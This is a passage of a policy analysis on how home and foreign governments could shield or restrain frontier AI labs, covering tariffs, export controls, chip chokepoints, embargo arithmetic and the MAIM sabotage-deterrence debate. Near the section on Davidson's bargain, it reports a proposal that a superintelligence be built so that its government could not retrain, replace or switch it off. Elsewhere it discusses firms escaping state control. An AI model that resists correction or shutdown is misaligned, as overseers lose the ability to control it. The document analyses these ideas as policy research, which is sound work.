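France and Poland did not give way. The United States had threatened France before, when it investigated the French tax in 2019 and planned tariffs that it later suspended. Poland's finance minister, Andrzej Domański, said in May 2026 that "we are the ones who set taxes in Poland", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Poland Stands By Digital Services Tax Plan, Rebuffing US Threats* (2026). A bill his government published on 31 July would introduce a 3 percent tax in January 2027, according to KPMG's *Poland* (2026).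 Both countries belong to the EU, which negotiates trade for all its members, and both faced Trump after the Supreme Court had taken away his quickest way to impose tariffs. Either fact could explain why they held out when Canada did not.

In July 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, objected to the latest Google fine and called two EU measures on Android and Google Search "de facto forced technology transfer" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). The European Commission had opened proceedings on the same services in January to help other AI developers compete with Gemini. Some of those developers are American, so defending one American firm abroad can hurt another.

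The US has been slower to impose tariffs. In November 2026 the USTR proposed a 15 percent tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). But it based the proposal on excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, not on the EU's treatment of Google (USTR, 2026).

The EU has also given Washington more of a hearing. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes Greer as saying in April that the two sides were discussing the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever". In June the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, was reportedly chosen to lead a dialogue on its digital cases against American companies (*EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen*, 2026). The concession is modest, but it lets the leading firm's home government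 argue its case before the regulator decides.

None of these disputes was about a frontier model's safety. If the European Commission opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act, the US government's reaction will be better evidence of how it protects AI labs.

### China's way

China protects its technology as much as its companies. In August 2020, weeks after Trump moved to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China put recommendation algorithms under export control. ByteDance then needed Chinese approval to sell TikTok's algorithm, the most valuable part of the app. The American business did not pass to a new company until January 2026. ByteDance kept nearly 20 percent of the business and licensed the algorithm to the new owners. China could not prevent the transfer permanently, but it delayed it by more than five years and secured much better terms.

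The same month, China's commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese engineers had founded and moved to Singapore. Since 2021, China's blocking rules have also let the ministry forbid companies to obey foreign laws it considers unjustified. A separate law from that year forbids companies to hand data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission.

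The Chinese government controls its leading firms more tightly than the US government does. In November 2020 it stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised regulators. The following April it fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met Ma and other technology executives to encourage private business, a few weeks after DeepSeek's success raised hopes of catching up with American AI. Rivalry with the United States probably contributed to this friendlier approach, although the weak economy was another reason for it.

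The Cairo Review calls China's approach to AI "state steering". Officials can influence labs through model registration, data rules, public contracts and the allocation of computing power, so they rarely need to seize one. A takeover might also drive away the researchers who make a lab valuable. Beijing faces its own version of the paradox, because it can easily restrain its labs but might lose ground to the United States if it does.

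### When the host restrains its own firm

The American government has investigated its leading AI labs even while defending American technology companies abroad. The FTC began a consumer protection inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, Curi reports.

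The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. It would have a case if, for example, a lab had promised customers safeguards that it knew did not work. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order that lasts for decades and seek heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating such an order. In 2021 the FTC also made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with its users' pictures. Deleting a frontier model would be a far more serious penalty, and a court case over it could last longer than the model stays useful.

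Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. This does not prove that enforcement is neutral, because the administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military use. However, OpenAI also received a subpoena, and it had no such public quarrel.

Virkkunen argued in September that American courts end up policing technology companies much as EU regulators do, according to Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026). The Justice Department's victory over Google supports her argument. The US government had sued Google over its search monopoly years before Trump condemned Europe for fining the company.

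### What decides between shielding and restraining

On June 12, 2026, the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. Two weeks later, Trump threatened tariffs on any country that taxed American technology companies. Both actions fit a government that wants to control its leading firms itself and objects when other governments try to. Aslak Berg of the Centre for European Reform, quoted in *Trump targets EU digital taxes with 100% tariff threat* (2026), described the tariff threat as an attempt to make access to the American market depend on "compliance with US preferences".

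Whether a home government protects its firm also depends on the kind of harm involved. The US government has acted against American firms over hacking, military secrets and risks to American consumers. It has had much less sympathy for complaints that an American company was crushing European competitors or paying too little tax in Europe. A foreign government would therefore do better to show that a firm threatened Americans than to complain about the firm's market share.

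Owning part of a lab could give a government more reason to protect it from foreign pressure. In June, Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading labs, and his administration already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A government that owned 10 percent of a lab would lose $10 billion on paper if foreign regulation cut the lab's value by $100 billion. It would also see more of what the lab was doing, but it would have less reason to slow the lab down.

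### If the host came to fear its own firm

A government that was losing control of its leading firm might welcome foreign pressure. European sales bans would leave the firm less money for chips, and foreign courts could seize its property outside the United States. Officials could also blame foreigners for restrictions the officials wanted themselves. The Japanese call such pressure *gaiatsu*. In trade talks in 1989 and 1990, American demands helped Japanese reformers weaken a law that small shopkeepers had used to keep out large stores.

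The home government could act fastest by ending its retaliation. Trump could withdraw a tariff threat in a day, and European officials who had held back for fear of losing a trade deal could then act. Using powers they already have, Washington could also repeat its export order and the Commission could withdraw the firm's models from sale, while other countries closed the data centres the firm rented on their territory. These steps could take effect within days, but only if the governments had already agreed that the firm was dangerous.

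Formal cooperation has been much slower. Under agreements from the 1990s, American and European competition authorities can ask each other to act against harmful conduct on the other's territory. The Justice Department asked the European Commission to act in January 1997, over claims that European airlines were disadvantaging an American flight-booking system. The Commission settled the main complaint three and a half years later, in July 2000. Cooperation went faster when both sides had open cases, as in 1994, when they negotiated a settlement with Microsoft together.

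In Davidson's nine-month example, the governments would have no time to create a new procedure, and distrust would delay them further. A European government that had faced tariffs for regulating American firms might suspect that Washington wanted help against one lab to favour another. Washington might not want to admit its weakness, least of all to China, which could try to exploit it. The United States and China considered a dialogue on frontier AI at their May 2026 summit in Beijing. The Cairo Review expects serious political obstacles, but a crisis communication channel would be far easier to use if it were set up before a government needed it.

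The American government might also be divided. Congress and the armed forces could come to fear the firm while the president still depended on its money, its advice or its AI systems. If foreign officials then agreed to a quiet request for help from the Pentagon, the White House could respond with tariffs on their countries.

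## Could foreign states cut one AI firm off from chips?

Tariff threats can make a European regulator hesitate, but they don't end the United States' dependence on other countries for chips. American companies design most of the chips that frontier labs use, but rely on machines, factories and materials in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and China to make them. Any of those governments could stop exports without first winning a case in court, but it would be much harder to stop the chips from reaching one particular company.

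### From design to data centre

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design most of the chips that American labs use, with software that comes almost entirely from American companies. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts the American share of that software at 96 percent, using industry data from about 2021.

A factory then prints the design onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and project the circuit pattern onto it. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, builds about 70 a year, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. MacroPolo estimates that each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. Japanese firms such as JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical dominate the supply of photoresist, as ORF Middle East notes. Two other Japanese firms hold 96 percent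 of the market for the machines that apply it, according to Lin.

Taiwan's TSMC makes 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to MacroPolo. TSMC also packages AI chips, joining each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data. Only three companies make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. ForcedAlpha (2026), a data vendor, puts the South Korean share at about 79 percent. Manufacturers then mount the finished chips in servers and ship them to data centres.

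China's main contribution to chipmaking is rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Chips contain very little of them, but the magnets and lasers in chipmaking machines need them.

| Step | Main suppliers and their share | Rough time to replace them | Who can block exports |
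|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | More than a decade | Netherlands, United States |
| Machines that apply photoresist | Screen and Tokyo Electron, 96% | Several years | Japan |
| Printing the most advanced chips | TSMC, about 90% | Five years or more | Taiwan, United States |
| Packaging AI chips | TSMC, most of the market | Two or three years | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, about 79% | Three years or more | South Korea, United States |
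| Refining rare earths | Chinese companies, over 90% | Five years or more | China |

The replacement times are estimates based on earlier projects. ASML began investing in EUV in the mid-1990s, but chipmakers did not mass-produce chips with it until 2019. TSMC announced its Arizona factory in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. Packaging capacity can grow faster. It was the main bottleneck for AI chips in late 2024, but TSMC's expansion had eased the shortage by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A newcomer would need longer than TSMC did to add packaging capacity.

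Governments could target AI more precisely by withholding high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging than by banning new EUV machines. EUV machines also print processors for phones and laptops. The four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced printing capacity in 2024 and 2025, so a ban on new machines would mostly hurt other industries. The same four companies bought nearly all the high-bandwidth memory made in the second half of 2025 and 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging, so withholding either would affect little besides AI.

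Stopping TSMC's chip packaging would affect an AI lab sooner than stopping ASML's machine deliveries. Without TSMC's packaging, deliveries of new AI chips would stop within months. Existing factories could keep making chips without new ASML machines, so a lab might notice nothing for a year or more.

### Sanctions on one named firm

The best precedent is what the United States did to Huawei. In May 2020 it barred factories anywhere in the world from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had also sold one of its phone brands.

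Taiwan has a similar list of foreign organisations that Taiwanese companies need a licence to supply. It added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in June 2025. If Taiwan and South Korea each listed an American lab, TSMC and the memory makers would need permission to sell it anything.

Barring TSMC from supplying one lab would change little for most labs, because they don't buy from TSMC. Huawei, by contrast, designed its own chips and ordered them directly. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Musk's company. To cut Anthropic off, Taiwan would have to let those companies buy chips only if they promised not to rent them to Anthropic, and then check that they kept the promise. The chips would be in American buildings that Taiwanese inspectors have no right to enter.

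A cloud company could also keep the promise without hurting the lab. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). It could use all its new chips for its own products and rent Anthropic the older ones they replaced. The only sure way to prevent this would be to cut off Google as well, which would extend the sanctions from one lab to much of the American technology industry.

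A lab that bought its own hardware could order it through a front company. In 2024 TSMC discovered that a Huawei AI processor contained a chip it had made for Sophgo, another Chinese company. Buyers can also stock up if they see restrictions coming. In January 2023 the Dutch government agreed to limit sales to China of ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are one generation older than EUV. ASML kept shipping them under licence until January 2024, and China's share of its sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how Chinese companies now use machines like these to make small amounts of near-frontier chips without EUV, at a higher cost.

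The current memory shortage makes selective sanctions easier. All three memory makers have sold out, and Epoch reports that the shortage will probably last through 2027. If SK Hynix refused an order meant for one lab, it could immediately sell the same memory to another customer. South Korea would lose few sales, so its main worry would be retaliation from Washington.

### Why the Dutch have so little leverage

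That worry has shaped Dutch policy for years. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the talks on DUV machines between 2022 and 2024. The Americans had held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and none of them named the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying tougher action.

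ASML depends too heavily on the United States for the Dutch to threaten Washington convincingly. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego builds the EUV light source, and the company makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The foreign direct product rule, which Washington used against Huawei, lets it control foreign goods made with American technology. Washington can't order ASML to sell a machine, but it could withhold parts that ASML needs to build any.

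Congress may extend this power. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they did not, Washington would apply its own rules to any machine with even one American component (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). The Dutch foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), and the trade minister told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). But the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica in June, the same week he was lobbying Washington against the bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting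 ASML export curbs*).

The bill is about China, but Washington could apply similar pressure if the Dutch withheld machines to restrain an American lab. guywj writes in *The Limits of Leverage* that owning ASML has arguably led others to push the Dutch around more, because the company is so useful to them.

Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if three conditions all hold. The leading power must be unable to replace what the middle power withholds, must lose more from the cut-off than the middle power does, and must be unable to make it back down by retaliating. The Netherlands easily meets the first condition because of ASML, but it fails the other two.

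### Rare earths and Nexperia

China came much closer to meeting all three. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The resulting shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago car plant for a week in May. In October China announced much wider controls. These also covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and they required case-by-case review of sales for advanced chipmaking.

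President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, but three weeks after China's announcement he and President Xi reached a truce. The United States halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods, from 20 to 10 percent, and suspended a new rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended its October controls for a year, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Exporters still need licences for the seven metals China restricted in April, according to Global Rift. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China has also suspended a ban on selling gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, to the United States, though sales to American military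 users are still banned.

China's threat over rare earths changed American policy within weeks, but China used it to win concessions from a government, not to restrain a company. Its licensing system could in principle single out a company, because officials can ask who will use the goods. But an AI lab doesn't buy rare earths itself, so China, like Taiwan, would have to trace materials through several other companies.

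The Dutch government did try to control one company, and China retaliated. In September 2025 the government feared that Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, was moving Nexperia's technology and money to China. The economy minister used a 1952 law to give himself power over Nexperia's decisions, and a court suspended its Chinese chief executive. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips for cars and finishes about 70 percent of them in China. Within days China blocked exports of those chips, and Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico.

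In November 2025 China let civilian shipments resume and the Dutch minister suspended his order. Nexperia's two halves are still fighting a year later. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech says a recent Dutch ruling against it has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). The court-appointed managers are now looking for investors (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

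Nexperia's chips cost a few cents each and other companies make similar ones, yet the Netherlands gave way in about seven weeks. A government that acted against a frontier AI firm would have to expect the firm's home state to respond at least as strongly.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The Netherlands could withstand American retaliation more easily if the whole EU responded on its behalf. In 2023, the EU created a law for this purpose, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, after China blocked trade with Lithuania in a dispute over Taiwan. It applies when a foreign government restricts or threatens to restrict trade or investment to change a policy of the EU or one of its members.

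The European Commission first investigates, normally for up to four months. The member states' ministers then have about two months to decide whether coercion has taken place. A finding of coercion needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The EU then seeks talks with the foreign government. If these fail, the Commission can impose tariffs, exclude companies from public contracts, limit trade in services, suspend intellectual property rights or restrict exports. A large enough majority of member states can block these measures.

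The power to restrict exports matters especially for chips. Each EU member state normally sets its own export controls, so Washington can put pressure on the Dutch alone. If the EU restricted exports as a whole, Washington would have to threaten all 27 countries.

However, the EU has not yet used the law. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* attributes this to the ministers' vote, which lets political hesitation stop the process before anyone has proposed a countermeasure. It suggests letting the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while member states control the response. France and Germany want a faster way to retaliate, according to the Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026). But a new procedure may not help much if governments are afraid to use it. *Europe needs new trade tools*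 (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) argues that the obstacle is political rather than technical.

The law also has a gap for AI firms because it covers only coercion by foreign governments. If a firm that no longer obeyed Washington threatened to withdraw its AI from Europe unless the EU dropped a regulation, the Commission might have no government to accuse.

### Davidson's bargain

In Forethought's newsletter, Davidson proposes that the allies bargain with their chip supply. They would keep selling chips and chipmaking machines to the United States. In return, their businesses would get frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get access comparable to the American military's.

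The allies could make the bargain harder to break by hosting data centres for the labs in exchange for guaranteed access, or by investing in the labs once they sell shares to the public. But foreign data centres and customers would also strengthen the labs in disputes with Washington, which is a serious drawback if the danger is a firm becoming too powerful for its host state to control.

To back the bargain, the allies would threaten to sell their chips and machines to China in return for Chinese AI. Davidson admits that this is far from anything governments would consider today. Chinese AI is a real alternative because China's best models are only months behind. But Taiwan would be strengthening a government that claims its territory, and South Korea and Japan rely on American troops for their defence. Washington could also use its control over American parts to stop ASML from selling its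 best machines to China.

Whether an ally should carry out the threat depends on what it would gain and lose. Suppose access to frontier AI is worth A to the ally, withholding chips costs it C, American retaliation costs it R, and the threat has a probability p of restoring access. Withholding chips makes sense only if

p × A > C + R.

If access is worth $100 billion, lost sales cost $30 billion and retaliation costs $50 billion, a cutoff is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80 percent. Davidson's other measures lower that threshold. An ally whose economy runs on frontier AI has more to gain from restoring access, and a credible offer from China would reduce the cost of lost sales.

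The United States might abandon the bargain once it had superintelligence and no longer needed allied chips. Davidson therefore proposes that the allies, once governments understand the stakes, demand an agreed means of disabling American data centres if Washington withdraws access. This could also restrain a firm that had escaped Washington's control, as long as it still depended on those data centres.

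As a backup, Davidson wants the allies to insist that any superintelligence be designed to refuse to help crush other countries. This would bind the United States only if its government could not retrain the AI, replace it or switch it off. Davidson concedes that giving an AI so much power might seem insane to Americans, and that outsiders could hardly verify the arrangement, because they would have to judge who would win a fight between the AI and the people trying to disable it.

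### A treaty of middle powers

The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, which proposed the treaty coalition against superintelligence, want it to rely mainly on trade. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population, so the first countries to sign would not have to confront a superpower alone.

The population requirement is the harder one to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Taiwan have about 30 percent of world GDP but less than 10 percent of the world's population, or about 790 million people. They would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Brazil. A coalition could also meet both requirements without Taiwan or the Netherlands, but it would then have little control over chips.

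Treaty members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and limit imports of AI services from them. If a country crossed agreed limits on AI research, members would respond together, first with stricter export controls, then with targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. As the coalition grew, countries would lose more by staying out, and one superpower might eventually join to restrain the other.

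In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises the proposal for being honest about what it would require but thinks it would be impossible to persuade governments to adopt it. Members would have no way to back down and could gain a lot by leaving. Suppose the embargo costs each member $50 billion a year, and the United States offers to end that loss for one of them and give it AI access worth another $80 billion. If the embargo would survive without that member, the others would have to threaten a penalty of at least $130 billion to make it stay.

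The problem is worse with countries that control a chokepoint. The embargo would probably fail if Taiwan left, though it might survive without Portugal. Washington would therefore make its best offers to the members whose departure would most weaken the embargo.

A defender of the treaty, answering a similar objection online, suggested very heavy penalties for members that left. The defender also argued that governments would resist American offers if they believed superintelligence would end their independence or kill their citizens. That may be true, but it makes the treaty depend on a belief that few governments hold today. The treaty's designers also expect sanctions to become less effective over time, because a superpower that thought it was near superintelligence would accept enormous temporary losses.

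Leicht grants that the chip suppliers have real leverage. He considers using it economically suicidal, but warns that they might do so in desperation if AI threatened them badly enough.

### Chips already running

Even a perfectly enforced embargo would leave a firm with the chips it already had. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that data centres replace their chips and servers every three to six years. Suppose a firm has been doubling its computing power every year, its chips last five years, and all deliveries stop today. The table compares its computing power with what it would have had without the embargo, starting from 100.

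| Time since deliveries stopped | With normal deliveries | With no deliveries | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 119 | 99 | 17% |
| 9 months | 168 | 98 | 42% |
| 1 year | 200 | 97 | 52% |
| 2 years | 400 | 90 | 77% |
| 3 years | 800 | 77 | 90% |

After nine months the firm has lost almost none of its original computing power, because most of its chips are new. It could also get more out of them, because software efficiency has recently tripled each year, which amounts to a 2.3-fold improvement in nine months. A firm that had automated its research might improve its software much faster, and an embargo would do little to prevent this.

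An embargo would be a stronger check on the next stage of growth, when the firm would need robots and factories as well as software. Robots also need chips, and their motors use the same kinds of magnets as electric cars. China could therefore slow the growth of the firm's physical capital even if it had no effect on the firm's research.

Governments would have to close data centres to reduce the computing power already in use. A country could cut off electricity to data centres on its territory within hours, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that shutting down even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power would do real harm. But most of that computing power is in the United States, where foreign governments could not shut it down without Washington's agreement or an attack.

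## Would the threat of sabotage hold back a runaway AI project?

A government that can't switch off a data centre in another country could still threaten to wreck it. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that states would use such threats to stop each other from racing to superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They reasoned that a state that wanted to dominate the world through AI would hold back because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

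The proposal is about states, mainly the United States and China, and many critics doubt that it would work even between them. A company that had become more powerful than its government would be harder to deter.

### The case for MAIM

If only one country had superintelligence, it could invent new weapons much faster than anyone else and might even find a way to overcome its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use such power peacefully. They expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated AI research, which could turn a lead of months into a much larger one. The leading country could also lose control of its AI, which would threaten its allies as much as its enemies.

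Rivals would have a strong motive to interfere, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they also have the means. Frontier AI needs huge, expensive data centres, and security at most labs is lax. A rival could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly would give the other side several chances to back down.

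MAIM's proponents also want governments to reduce the danger by telling each other which projects they could not tolerate, accepting inspections, and building data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. Governments would also avoid fortifying them so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the advice that they should. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the world would be safer if governments promised not to sabotage each other's data centres.

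### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the situation in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without suffering a devastating reply. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the logic as a calculation. Suppose a first strike wins a prize V if it destroys the enemy's arsenal, which happens with probability π. If it fails, the attacker suffers destruction D, and the attempt costs I either way. Striking pays only if

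V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 10, a first strike with an even chance of success makes sense only if the prize is worth more than 120. If the chance of success is only 10 percent, the prize must be worth more than 1,000. An arsenal that will almost certainly survive a first strike therefore deters nearly any attack.

The paper finds that the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't make either country in a race to advanced AI more cautious. Waiting doesn't reduce the risk, since the rival's AI could cause the same disaster. The threat of sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), could restore some caution by adding a loss that falls only on the country that races.

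But under MAIM, a state attacks a research project before it succeeds, rather than retaliating after an attack as it would under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks it reverses the Cold War's logic, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, while MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to do so.

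Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. That is fair, but any threat works only if the other side knows what it is forbidden to do, believes that the threatener can and will act, and expects to be better off if it complies.

### A line that both sides can see

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives three tests for a red line. Whoever makes the threat must be able to explain the line and see when somebody crosses it, and nobody should be able to reach the dangerous outcome without crossing it.

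Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has nothing as unmistakable as a missile launch. A lab could go from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them in many small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Those steps have already begun. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that coding agents have a crucial role in AI engineering. Abecassis adds that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge with much less information.

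A government could sabotage a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence, and prepare to sabotage the effort, when China only wants to launch a national cloud service. Officials could also count a rival's chips correctly but miss a better algorithm. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, partly because its developers had needed much less hardware than American labs. Closer spying would help, but the country being spied on can't easily tell whether the spies want to monitor its research or steal it.

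Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a fully autonomous research programme is a usable red line. They say most projections put months or years between the start of recursive self-improvement and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They also say the line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. If a rival misunderstood the line, a small act of sabotage would show that it had gone too far.

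The comparison is only partly convincing, because everybody would notice a power cut, while a secret research programme might go undetected. The threatening government would have to decide from patchy intelligence whether anything had happened.

Inspections could fill the gap, and MAIM's proponents hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but has to make the threat to get the inspections. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets unconnected with dangerous research until the other side let inspectors in, but that would be a far more aggressive policy.

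### How much delay sabotage could buy

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop a determined country. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects down. Mazarr and RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

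A 2026 model estimates how long attacks on computing power would delay a country's progress toward superintelligence. It starts with the amount of training computation that superintelligence might need, then projects how much computing power the United States and China will have and how quickly better algorithms will let them do more with it. Finally, it removes some of that computing power and calculates how much later the country would reach the target.

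| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centres or chip production | Data centres alone: little delay. Chip production alone: nearly ten times as much at its peak, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Both, in one campaign | A similar peak, but attacks remain useful for longer |
| Maximal | Both, followed by most new computing power as it comes into use | The longest delays |

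In the model, attacks delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence never delay it by more than three years.

Destroying data centres achieves little because countries are adding new ones so quickly. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and plans to double that every year. If an attack destroys 90 units but the planned construction continues, the country will have 110 units a year later.

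| Years after the attack | Without the attack | With the attack | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 110 | About 10 months |
| 2 | 400 | 310 | About 4 months |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | About 2 months |

Attacking chip production does more, because it prevents growth in the country's chip supply. But, like an embargo, it leaves the country with the chips it already has, so it works best years in advance, when governments have the least evidence that would persuade them to risk a war.

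The victim can also recover by giving its best lab most of the country's remaining computing power. In the model, the government hands over nine-tenths of it, and the lab stops serving customers so that it can use everything for research. Suppose the lab had 25 of the country's 100 units and used 15 of them for research. If an attack destroys 80 units, the lab gets 18 of the remaining 20, which is more than it used for research before. The country's other AI companies and their customers are left with only 2 units.

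Sabotage could frighten a government into giving its leading lab far more computing power than it had, as Washington might if China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI. In the model, this response nearly cancels the effect of a medium attack. After some minimal attacks, the leading lab advances faster than it would have in peacetime.

Several assumptions shorten the model's estimated delays. It assumes that AI speeds up AI research, so better algorithms soon make up for lost chips. It also assumes that the victim keeps building on schedule, although private investors would probably stop paying for data centres that a foreign state might bomb, so the government would have to replace their money. Finally, it assumes that the attacker destroys only computing power, so researchers and their knowledge survive.

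Other assumptions may overstate what an attacker could do. The model estimates the effect of losing a given share of computing power, but does not cover whether a military could destroy that much. Even a conservative count gives several dozen targets. China would find such an attack much harder than the United States would, because it would have more sites to hit and less ability to fight far from home. It also relies on imported Nvidia chips, so attacking America's supply would damage its own.

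Hendrycks and Khoja think threats of sabotage would be useful even against a rival determined to continue. The rival would have to spend time and money protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research, and it might avoid the riskiest methods. If it refused all talks and fortified its labs, other governments would at least know what it intended.

### Who would risk a war?

Sabotage could bring retaliation, so a government might be afraid to carry out its threat. The US nuclear posture review of 2018 suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might accept some risk that the United States would dominate China later rather than risk a nuclear war now.

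In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider two reasons a state might start a war over advanced AI: to secure the technology's advantages or to deny them to a rival. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A government might take a similar risk if it could clearly see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

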